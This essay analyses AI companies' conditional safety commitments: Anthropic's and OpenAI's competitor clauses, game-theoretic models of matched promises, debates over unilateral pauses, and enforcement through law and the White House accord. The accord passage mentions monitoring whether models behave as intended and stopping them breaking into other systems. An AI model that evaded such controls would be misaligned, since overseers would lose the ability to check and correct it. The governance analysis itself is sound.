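Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. An appendix describes three scenarios in which competitors' conduct creates a duty for Anthropic.

| Scenario | Trigger | Duty | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed | The delay ends when Anthropic has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
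| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can | The delay ends when Anthropic matches them, as far as it can tell |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying anything | The policy states no end |

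A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. This could happen if Anthropic's models were able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It could also happen if AI progress were twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. The first two scenarios therefore concern models far more capable than those that needed the ASL-3 safeguards.

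The scenarios leave out what may be the most likely case, in which Anthropic and a careless rival cross the threshold in the same month. The first two scenarios don't apply because Anthropic isn't in the lead and the rival can't show that it has contained the risk. The third might require Anthropic to copy a useful safeguard, but not to stop work until the safeguard is ready. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which leaves the decision open.

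If Anthropic justifies carrying on partly by arguing that its models add little to a high risk that other developers already impose, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

### OpenAI's right to lower its safeguards

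OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction, starting from a full set of safeguards and allowing OpenAI to lower them if another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. To lower them, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Even then, it must stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

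OpenAI can take its rivals into account without using this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. A careless release by another company could therefore lower the standard for OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI might never be required to announce an adjustment.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. When OpenAI announced in August that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, it did not mention the clause, so the announcement provides no evidence of how the clause would work under pressure.

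### Why rivals might keep a matched promise

Game theorists have shown how rivals can keep promises to each other without a court to enforce them. In the table below, which uses invented figures, two companies decide each year whether to keep strong safeguards or cut them. The first number in each cell is company A's profit and the second is company B's.

| | B keeps safeguards | B cuts safeguards |
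|---|---|---|
| A keeps safeguards | 10, 10 | 2, 16 |
| A cuts safeguards | 16, 2 | 5, 5 |

If the companies meet only once, each earns more by cutting, whatever the other does. Both then earn 5, although both could have earned 10. If they meet every year, each can threaten to cut its own safeguards for good once the other has done so. Let R be the profit when both keep their safeguards (10), T the profit from cutting alone (16) and P the profit when both cut (5). Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit next year. A company keeps its safeguards if

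T − R ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (R − P)

The left side is the one-year gain from cutting, which is 6. The right side is today's value of losing 5 in every later year. If δ is 0.8, the right side is 20, which exceeds 6, so the promise holds. With these profits, it holds for any δ of at least 6/11, or about 0.55.

In the terms of the earlier test, g is 6, L is 20, and q is the chance that the rival notices the breach. If q falls to 0.3, the expected loss is 6, equal to g, and the promise is only just worth keeping. This arrangement is appealing because the rival enforces it. The rival needs no lawyers or inspectors to impose the penalty, because it does so by cutting its own safeguards, which is also its most profitable choice once the agreement has collapsed.

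A matched promise can still weaken when its trigger occurs. Suppose a valuable new model raises the payoff for being the only company to cut safeguards from 16 to 40. The gain from cutting is now 30 and the threatened loss is still 20, so the company cuts. Only companies that care much more about the future, with a δ of at least 0.86, would hold back.

### Asking less when the temptation is high

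Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel model shows how an agreement can survive such a moment. Demand varies randomly, and members observe it before setting their prices. If there are N members, each earns 1/N of the joint profit by charging the agreed price, but could take almost all of it by charging slightly less. A member that cheats loses its share of future cartel profits. That loss doesn't depend on today's demand, because in the model today's demand doesn't predict tomorrow's. Cheating therefore pays only if the joint profit exceeds a fixed level. In a boom, the cartel lowers its price just enough to keep the joint profit at that level.

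The companies in the example could do something similar. When the gain from cutting all their safeguards is 30 and the threatened loss is 20, they can't sustain an agreement to keep all of them. But if the gain is proportional to the safeguards they give up, they could agree to keep two-thirds, since cutting those would gain them only 20, no more than the threatened loss. An exception that releases a company from its whole duty therefore gives up more safeguards than necessary.

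OpenAI's clause is closer to the cartel's remedy, because it lets the company lower its safeguards without abandoning them. Anthropic also has a floor, because it promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better whatever its rivals do. But it based that floor on what it thought it could achieve alone, and rivals acting together might be able to sustain much more.

The remedy is riskier for AI than for cartels. In the cartel model, a boom passes and the price goes back up. But an AI model that can automate research will probably not become less valuable the following year, so a relaxation that a company calls temporary might never end.

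*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) studies escape clauses in trade agreements. A government that signs a trade agreement can't predict when a domestic industry will demand protection so strongly that refusing would be too politically damaging. An escape clause lets the government raise a tariff temporarily if it accepts a penalty, and cooperation then resumes. Without the clause, it might break the agreement outright. The penalty has to be large enough to stop governments from using the clause whenever they like, but small enough that they prefer it to breaking the agreement.

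In the example, the right price for using the exception is between 6 and 20. At a price of 15, a company would keep its safeguards in an ordinary year, when cutting them gains only 6. In the high-gain year, when cutting them gains 30, it would pay the 15 rather than lose 20 by destroying the agreement. At a price of 3, it would use the exception every year. At 25, it would never use the exception and would break its promise in the high-gain year.

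An AI company that uses an exception to its safety commitments mostly faces bad publicity and extra paperwork. OpenAI has to announce that it has lowered its safeguards, while Anthropic has to publish its reasoning and sometimes get approval from two bodies. Neither has to compensate anyone. Trade rules generally call for a government that uses an escape clause to offer its partners something of similar value, and those partners have good reason to insist on it because the tariff hurts their exporters. When an AI company lowers its safeguards, most of the danger falls on members of the public, who have no agreement with the company and no compensation to claim. If the company would gain more from using the exception in an ordinary year than it would lose from the publicity, the penalty for using it is too small.

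### When two AI firms can slow down together

The payoffs above are invented, and they leave out the danger. In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so each has a selfish reason to worry about racing. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capabilities and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and α is larger than β. Racing raises a firm's capabilities at speed 1, and safety knowledge advances at a slower speed, s. The model summarises the danger as an effective hazard, λ. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual risk, which may grow as they race.

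Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with safety knowledge. If both slow to speed s, they avoid the hazard, and each gives up profit growth of (1 − s)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gives up more, (1 − s)α, because its rival's progress still reduces its profit at the full rate. These two quantities divide the possible outcomes into three ranges.

| Effective hazard | What the firms do in equilibrium |
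|---|---|
| λ below (1 − s)(α − β) | They race. No equilibrium of the main kind studied keeps both at the pace of safety knowledge |
| λ between the two quantities | They may race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other |
| λ above (1 − s)α | They can slow down together, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

One of the paper's examples sets α = 2, β = 1 and s = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is about 0.9, and one firm has a small lead. If both firms are willing to slow down, the leader waits for its rival to catch up, and they then advance together at the speed of safety knowledge. If the rival always races, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, compared with 0.3448 by racing immediately. The leader would earn about 1.5% less by slowing down alone, so it races.

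A competitor clause could do the most good in this middle range of hazard, because each firm wants to slow down only if the other does. When the hazard is smaller, the firms would break a promise even if it were matched. When it is larger, a leader that is level with safety knowledge gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so the case for waiting for others is weaker. Much of the disagreement about unilateral pauses could therefore be about how large the hazard is.

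In the model, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, because the disaster is a penalty that nobody has to enforce. This effect depends on executives recognising the danger. If the true hazard is 0.9 and a company believes it is 0.3, the company will want to race no matter what its rival promises. The model also has only two firms, which agree about the risk, so it doesn't cover how a careless third developer would affect their restraint.

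*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also examines the repeated-game threat that both firms will race forever if either departs from the agreed pace. If the hazard never rises above the upper boundary, this threat sustains permanent restraint exactly when each firm does at least as well if both slow down as if both race, at every level of capability they will reach. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a racing rival when the hazard does not exceed that boundary.

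Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Suppose a company keeps a model hidden from rivals for a fixed time before releasing it. The company can use that delay to race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, the firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough. With the values above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula limits the delay to about 0.61 units of time. A firm that raced for that long while its rival stood still could more than triple its profit. Embedded evaluators could help by revealing internal progress earlier, so a company that favours matched promises has a reason to admit them first.

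### What a company has to know about its rivals

Anthropic's duties to delay apply only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, so it may continue when it is uncertain. Under OpenAI's clause, uncertainty about a rival leaves OpenAI's safeguards in force. If racing makes companies more secretive, the secrecy weakens Anthropic's duties but makes OpenAI's exception harder to use.

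Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. The second scenario is especially demanding because it requires evidence about every relevant competitor. Suppose there are five, all safe, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. It would have strong evidence about all five only 33% of the time, so its duty would usually not apply even though they had all behaved well.

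The first scenario may sound close to the present, but a commercial lead doesn't satisfy the trigger, which requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race", citing two consecutive profitable quarters and its success against OpenAI. He gave this as a reason not to let the company set the rules. But OpenAI had released Astra two weeks earlier, and Amodei had just said that AI was starting to speed up its own development "across the industry".

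Amodei also wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. That sounds like the second route to the highly capable threshold, but Anthropic itself decides whether progress has doubled. In July Anthropic specified that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly accelerated research while the overall rate of progress stayed constant or slowed. It reasoned that such a trend might continue, whereas it wanted the threshold to capture runaway acceleration, which it admitted had been difficult to define. Anthropic could sincerely conclude that the threshold had or had not been met, but concluding that it had would be far more expensive for the company.

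### Duties that end with the lead or cancel each other

Anthropic's first duty lasts only as long as its lead. If it is six months ahead and stops, a rival that continues at the same speed will catch up in six months. If the necessary safeguards take two years to build, Anthropic can resume 18 months before they are ready. Supporters can reply that six months of safety work is worth having, and that a company that had paused earlier and fallen behind would have no lead to use.

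The leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also waits for its rival, but in the restrained equilibrium both firms hold back once the rival catches up. Under Anthropic's policy, Anthropic would have to hold back at that point only if the rival had strong safety measures. A rival with weak measures would end Anthropic's duty to delay without triggering the duty to hold back. This makes the clause self-weakening, because such a rival also increases the danger and the pressure to continue.

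Promises that depend on rivals doing the same can fail even if every company is sincere. Suppose two companies each promise to contain a risk once they have strong evidence that the other has done so. They keep their promises if both contain it, but also if neither does, because then neither has the evidence that would oblige it to act. A company that is unsure of its rival therefore has a reason to wait.

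OpenAI's clause avoids this standoff by starting from strong safeguards. But if a third developer releases a dangerous model with weak protection, every company with a similar clause could seek to lower its safeguards to just above that developer's. Each might judge that its own change hardly affects the total risk, even though the combined effect could be large. The least careful developer would then set the standard for the others, the outcome that supporters of competitor clauses hoped to prevent.

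One reply is that companies can move first where the burden of doing so is small. Anthropic's third scenario helps because, if several companies adopted it, a good safeguard developed by one would spread to the others, and the clause would not require any of them to lower a standard. It would do little for safeguards that require a long pause, since it covers only those that a company can adopt with a burden similar to its competitor's.

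Companies could also choose the better outcome by agreeing on it directly. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists an agreement to pause at certain safety thresholds as one way they could collaborate. But he warns that fear of antitrust action may deter them, even if it is unfounded, because competition authorities are suspicious of rivals that agree to restrict output. Amodei likewise says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Companies can try to coordinate without a joint agreement by publishing separate clauses, but each must then guess how the others will interpret their own terms.

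Amodei has since proposed principles for AI legislation that would apply to every developer, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in November 2026. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better versions of itself. Such a limit would restrict careless rivals directly, while a competitor clause only lets a company respond to what they do.

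## The view that a company should bind itself without waiting for others

Competitor clauses make each company's commitment depend on what the others do, so any of them can cite a careless rival as its reason to continue. Some people therefore want a company to stop, or promise to stop, whatever its rivals do. A company hardly needs a promise to act safely when doing so requires little sacrifice. A promise that lapses as soon as rivals press ahead stops applying in the situation that made people want it.

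Supporters also think that a costly stop can persuade people who would not be persuaded by a warning. AI companies often warn of danger, and a warning that makes the product sound powerful does them little harm. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a company has found a serious danger. If the company would issue a warning 90% of the time when it had found one and 60% of the time when it hadn't, a warning should raise their estimate only to about 27%. If it would halt its largest training run 50% of the time when it had found a danger and 5% of the time when it hadn't, a halt should raise their estimate from 20% to about 71%.

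The numbers are invented, and they depend on outsiders interpreting the halt correctly. Opponents reply that a company that stopped alone might look deluded, and its rivals might find it easier to hire and raise money. A struggling company could also halt to save money and claim to be acting out of caution, so a halt by the market leader is the most informative.

### What people thought Anthropic had promised

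Anthropic's old pause commitment was the best-known promise of this kind. When the company withdrew it in February 2026, much of the anger was about what employees had said about it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him before they sailed past the Sirens. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

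Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects such accounts. It also quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who once scolded a critic for saying the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger now says he meant only that the text set clear conditions for pausing, not that Anthropic would never change them.

Many of these conversations were private, so outsiders can't check them. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, concedes that the original text and many employees' statements presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than the new policy reflects. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. He also recalls that staff could follow early discussion of something like the new approach from January 2025, more than a year before the public heard of it.

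Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to withdraw the promise openly rather than break it silently later or change the text just before a release. He still wants the company to face consequences for breaking its word, even if that was the right decision. He thinks the withdrawal leaves "no commitments, only statements of intent", since Anthropic has shown that it will drop a commitment that becomes too burdensome. That goes a little far, because Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 safeguards and publish Risk Reports, though its board can amend those promises too.

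According to Mowshowitz, the old policy's enforcement mechanism was that people would get angry if Anthropic broke it. In the q × L ≥ g test, that anger made up most of L. He has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that promises to take a stand later, and he credits Anthropic for standing up to the US Department of War.

### Scott Alexander's case against stopping alone

By the autumn of 2026, people were arguing about whether a company should pause immediately. The essayist Scott Alexander opposed calls for this in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which he defined as a strategy "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the full definition, which covers safety-minded companies that stop, employees who quit even if they work on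 safety, and countries that restrict AI, regardless of whether any of them expect others to carry on.

Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone, including governments, agrees to. His second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. Under what he calls Plan C, these companies would stay ahead of careless developers until AI was about to become dangerously superintelligent. They would then pause together, use their lead to make one system as safe as possible, and release it just before the others caught up. A company that stops early and alone gives up the lead this plan depends on.

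By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so much of the hope of a good outcome rests on Plan C. Alexander also thinks SURA makes even a global pause less likely. Mowshowitz calls the first point Alexander's strongest and accepts it, but he thinks reasonable calls to stop, as opposed to extreme ones, would probably help even without a global pause.

### Geoffrey Irving's plan for a limited pause

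Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposes a pause that works roughly as follows:

1. A leading company announces that it has stopped capability research. It may stop only its frontier training runs, or also smaller research aimed at making models more capable.
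2. The company defines the pause itself, around its existing teams and projects, which is less disruptive than a definition negotiated with rivals. It offers to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition over time.
3. It moves the affected staff to product work and to alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. It doesn't simply fire them.
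4. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

The last step answers much of Alexander's objection. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the careful company stays in front, 30% if a careless rival takes over, and 5% if everyone pauses. Stopping for good reduces the risk only if the company's example has more than a 40% chance of causing a general pause. If the company would resume after a short time when others don't pause, with the risk then at 21%, a chance of just over 6% is enough. Alexander could reply that 21% is too optimistic, since a pause of a few months might use up its whole lead.

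A short pause is also easier to enforce. In the first section's example, the company gained 200 by breaking its promise after the trigger and faced an expected penalty of 15. If the 200 came from avoiding a two-year pause, with the gain spread evenly over time, the same penalty would enforce a pause of nearly two months. Continuing product work during the pause further reduces the gain from breaking the promise, because the company can keep improving what it sells.

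Irving doesn't think companies would find a conditional pause easier to accept than pausing now, even though a company willing to stop alone might be expected to stop if its rivals do. Irving's reason is that a company pausing now only has to make a decision about its own work, while one that promises a conditional pause must later act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' strategies. A rival might announce a pause but continue the same work under another name, or it might have stopped only because its new data centre was late. Irving doesn't think companies tend to act on evidence of that kind.

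His plan only partly avoids the problem. The company must still judge whether others have followed, and if it is eager to resume, it can treat any doubt as proof that they haven't. But by then it has already stopped, and rivals and governments have had a chance to respond.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends a similar sequence between countries. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the offer was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

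### Vitalik Buterin's reply to Alexander

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the moral reasoning behind Plan C. He finds that reasoning much the same in practice as openly nationalist calls to win the AI race. Both assume that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that the good guys should therefore build it first.

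Buterin supports this with one of Alexander's own older essays, which praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon" because, unlike violence, it works better for people who are right. He thinks Plan C fails this standard, since people on both sides of a conflict usually believe they are right. If every developer acts on that belief, they all race. He has only "medium confidence" in his argument.

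Alexander answered that he does put bargaining first and accepts that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree. But he doesn't think the better side should surrender if bargaining fails, just as he wouldn't ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow Mexico's government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace doubts that the government, if it stopped the cartels, should then reward the citizens.

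In Alexander's comparisons, victory for the better side would be tolerable, while in Pace's the second racer is itself a grave danger. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much safer the careful company is. If the risk with that company in front were 28% instead of 20%, a chance of just over 8% that everyone would follow would be enough to justify even a permanent stop.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

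Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic was prepared to extend it. The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when bad news about its next product would have been especially unwelcome.

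The delay resembles Irving's plan in some ways. Anthropic set the terms itself, and a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. But the company didn't stop its other research or make the length of the delay depend on its rivals.

Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's experiments, in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. If Anthropic did this throughout the period when AI was taking over AI research, the full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later.

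The delay matters more as a signal. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever took a long pause that was costly in an important way, and people could reasonably disagree about whether this one counts. Either way, Anthropic chose the delay when it raised its own standards, so the episode shows that the company will sometimes slow down to its own disadvantage, but not that an earlier promise can make it do so.

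Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He adds that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but it is triggered by a belief held by the people who would lose most by acting on it. Outsiders can't observe that belief, so there is almost no chance that they would detect a broken promise.

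### Ways for a company to bind itself

The simplest way for a company to bind itself is to make a clear public statement, so that a breach would damage its reputation. Amodei describes how reputation can influence companies through hiring. He says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name the practice just to show they would fit in.

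Suppose a company would normally lose customers and recruits worth 100 if it breached a commitment. Once it has the best model, fewer of them will leave, and the loss might fall to 40. Even if a clearly worded promise keeps q at 0.9, the expected penalty is only 36, far below a gain of 200. The reputational penalty also falls only on companies that made promises. One reader of Mowshowitz's April essay complained that people were criticising Anthropic more for breaking its safety promises than OpenAI for not taking safety seriously.

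Employees can impose a larger loss by threatening to resign. They are also more likely than outsiders to notice a breach, so q is high. If 300 important researchers would leave and each departure would add 0.5 to the company's loss, L is 150. But if the trigger is a model that can do much of their work, each departure might add only 0.1, which would reduce L to 30. Resigning is also harder for employees if their unvested shares have become very valuable, although a stock market listing lets them sell the shares they already own. If the safety-minded employees resign now, as supporters of SURA want, they will not be able to threaten to resign when the trigger occurs.

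Departing employees can raise q further if they are free to speak. In a statement on *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Anthropic acknowledged that its severance agreements had routinely included non-disparagement terms. It said it was removing these terms and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

A company could also write the promise into its corporate charter, the legal document that creates it. (OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a statement of principles, not a corporate charter.) In Delaware, changing a corporate charter normally requires approval from both the board and the shareholders, so directors couldn't amend the promise alone, as Anthropic's directors could. But shareholders also profit from a breach, so after the trigger they have the same reason to vote the promise away. To prevent this, the charter would have to give a veto over amendments to someone who wouldn't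 profit from the breach.

Independent directors or trustees could hold that veto. If they own no shares, their own g is close to zero, and even a modest concern for their reputation could be enough for them to enforce the promise. But they need to be willing and able to use the veto. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is better than nothing, but he has little confidence in it, given its members and the company's record. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who recalls that Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with the promise of an ethics board. Yudkowsky says that Google broke that promise. After the sale, Hassabis could no longer threaten to choose another buyer.

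In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

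## The view that only law can hold companies to their promises

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff undid the decision by threatening to leave. A company can't so easily leave a state that controls access to its customers. Some people therefore think safety promises will hold only when a public authority can punish a company for breaking them. In *White House working group on AI*, Hardin (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, as saying that Big Tech "cannot self-regulate".

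The best argument for law is that it binds all rivals at once, so a company can obey it without losing its lead. In the earlier payoff table, a company gains 6 by cutting safeguards if its rival is careful and 3 if its rival is careless. With an expected fine of 7 for cutting, each company does better by keeping its safeguards whatever the other does. Each then earns 10, instead of the 5 it would earn if both cut, so companies might well want such a law. A competitor clause also requires companies to have strong evidence about each other's conduct, whereas under a law the regulator would collect that evidence.

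The company also can't repeal the law itself. Anthropic's board ended the pause commitment through the company's own amendment procedure, but a legislature has to vote in public to repeal a law.

The size of the fine still matters. An expected fine of 7 no longer deters a company once a valuable new model makes cutting safety work worth 30, as in the earlier example.

### What existing law can enforce

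California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later.

| Law | Does it fix a safety standard? | May the company rewrite its policy first? | Largest fine | Fines so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
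| SB 53 | No. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation | None known |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No. It takes much the same approach as SB 53 | Yes, on similar terms | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Only in general terms. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks" | Yes, but the duty in the Act remains | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None known |

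SB 53 makes a company's policy a legal duty for as long as the policy lasts. California's attorney general can sue a company that departs from its framework or makes materially false statements about following it. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which makes violations more likely to be detected. But a company that promises more risks more lawsuits, so the law gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law did nothing to prevent that decision, though the timing doesn't show that the law influenced it.

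Vague wording is a problem for legal enforcement too, because a court enforcing a company's own text would have to deal with any ambiguity the company left in it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

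The EU comes closer to setting a standard. Its voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define their own levels of acceptable risk and agree not to proceed with a model that exceeds them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A signatory can revise its framework, but it must send the new version to the Commission's AI Office. A company that revises its framework or leaves the code still has a duty to reduce systemic risk, but that duty is so general that the Commission might find it hard to prove a breach.

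### The largest fine and the gain from a breach

Suppose a company could earn an extra $10 billion a year by releasing a model that its framework forbids. It would earn back California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation in about 53 minutes, and New York's $3 million in less than three hours. California's attorney general could allege several violations, but would have to prove about 27 for every day of sales for the fines to match the gain.

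The EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or about 55 days of the extra earnings. If the chance of punishment were 30%, the expected fine would fall to $450 million, or about 16 days. An expected fine of that size might deter a company from skipping a two-week delay, but not a two-year one.

Small fines can still enforce small duties. A company gains little by failing to report an accident, so a $1 million fine and some bad publicity may be enough to make it report. The laws of California and New York are therefore better suited to forcing disclosure than to enforcing a pause.

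Taking a model off the market, unlike a fine, limits how much the company gains from its breach. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. If a regulator with worldwide reach could stop sales after a month, the company in the example would gain only about $833 million, and a $1.5 billion fine would deter it if the chance of punishment were at least 0.56. But unless the order also covered internal use, the company could keep using the model for its own research, where a model that can automate AI research might be most valuable and most dangerous.

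### How rival companies came to call for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and said that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately set the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the request had support from senior leaders as well as other staff. However, they did not ask for a law that would require anyone to use these tools.

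In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. The same month, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that slowing AI progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk had also said AI development needed to slow down. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. He welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI could start improving safety before Congress passed a law or relaxed antitrust rules for the industry.

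This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence that the companies would accept a binding limit. Admitting evaluators requires much less of a company than halting its best model, and the harder steps in Amodei's plan depended on governments that had not agreed to them.

Congress was moving slowly. On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described two senators from opposing parties, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, pressing their leaders for a vote on their own bill.

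### The White House accord of 29 September

The White House offered the companies an agreement instead. Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

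1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. Companies also ensure that their models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

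Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord created no new regulatory requirements and set no penalty. The four layers could make a company more likely to discover its own failures, but they don't set a level of danger at which it must stop. If the auditor finds a serious problem, the company's own directors are responsible for making sure the company fixes it.

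The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but they disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord initially had no deadlines. In December the six companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that by 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The deadlines make the accord somewhat firmer, because missing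 a published date would embarrass a company, but every commitment remains voluntary.

### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's five principles

Anthropic was also circulating a draft federal bill, and Politico published a leaked copy in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the outside evaluators. The draft told the court to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from failing to block it. The argument against blocking a model would therefore become stronger as the model became more valuable, so the law itself would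 have had the trigger problem.

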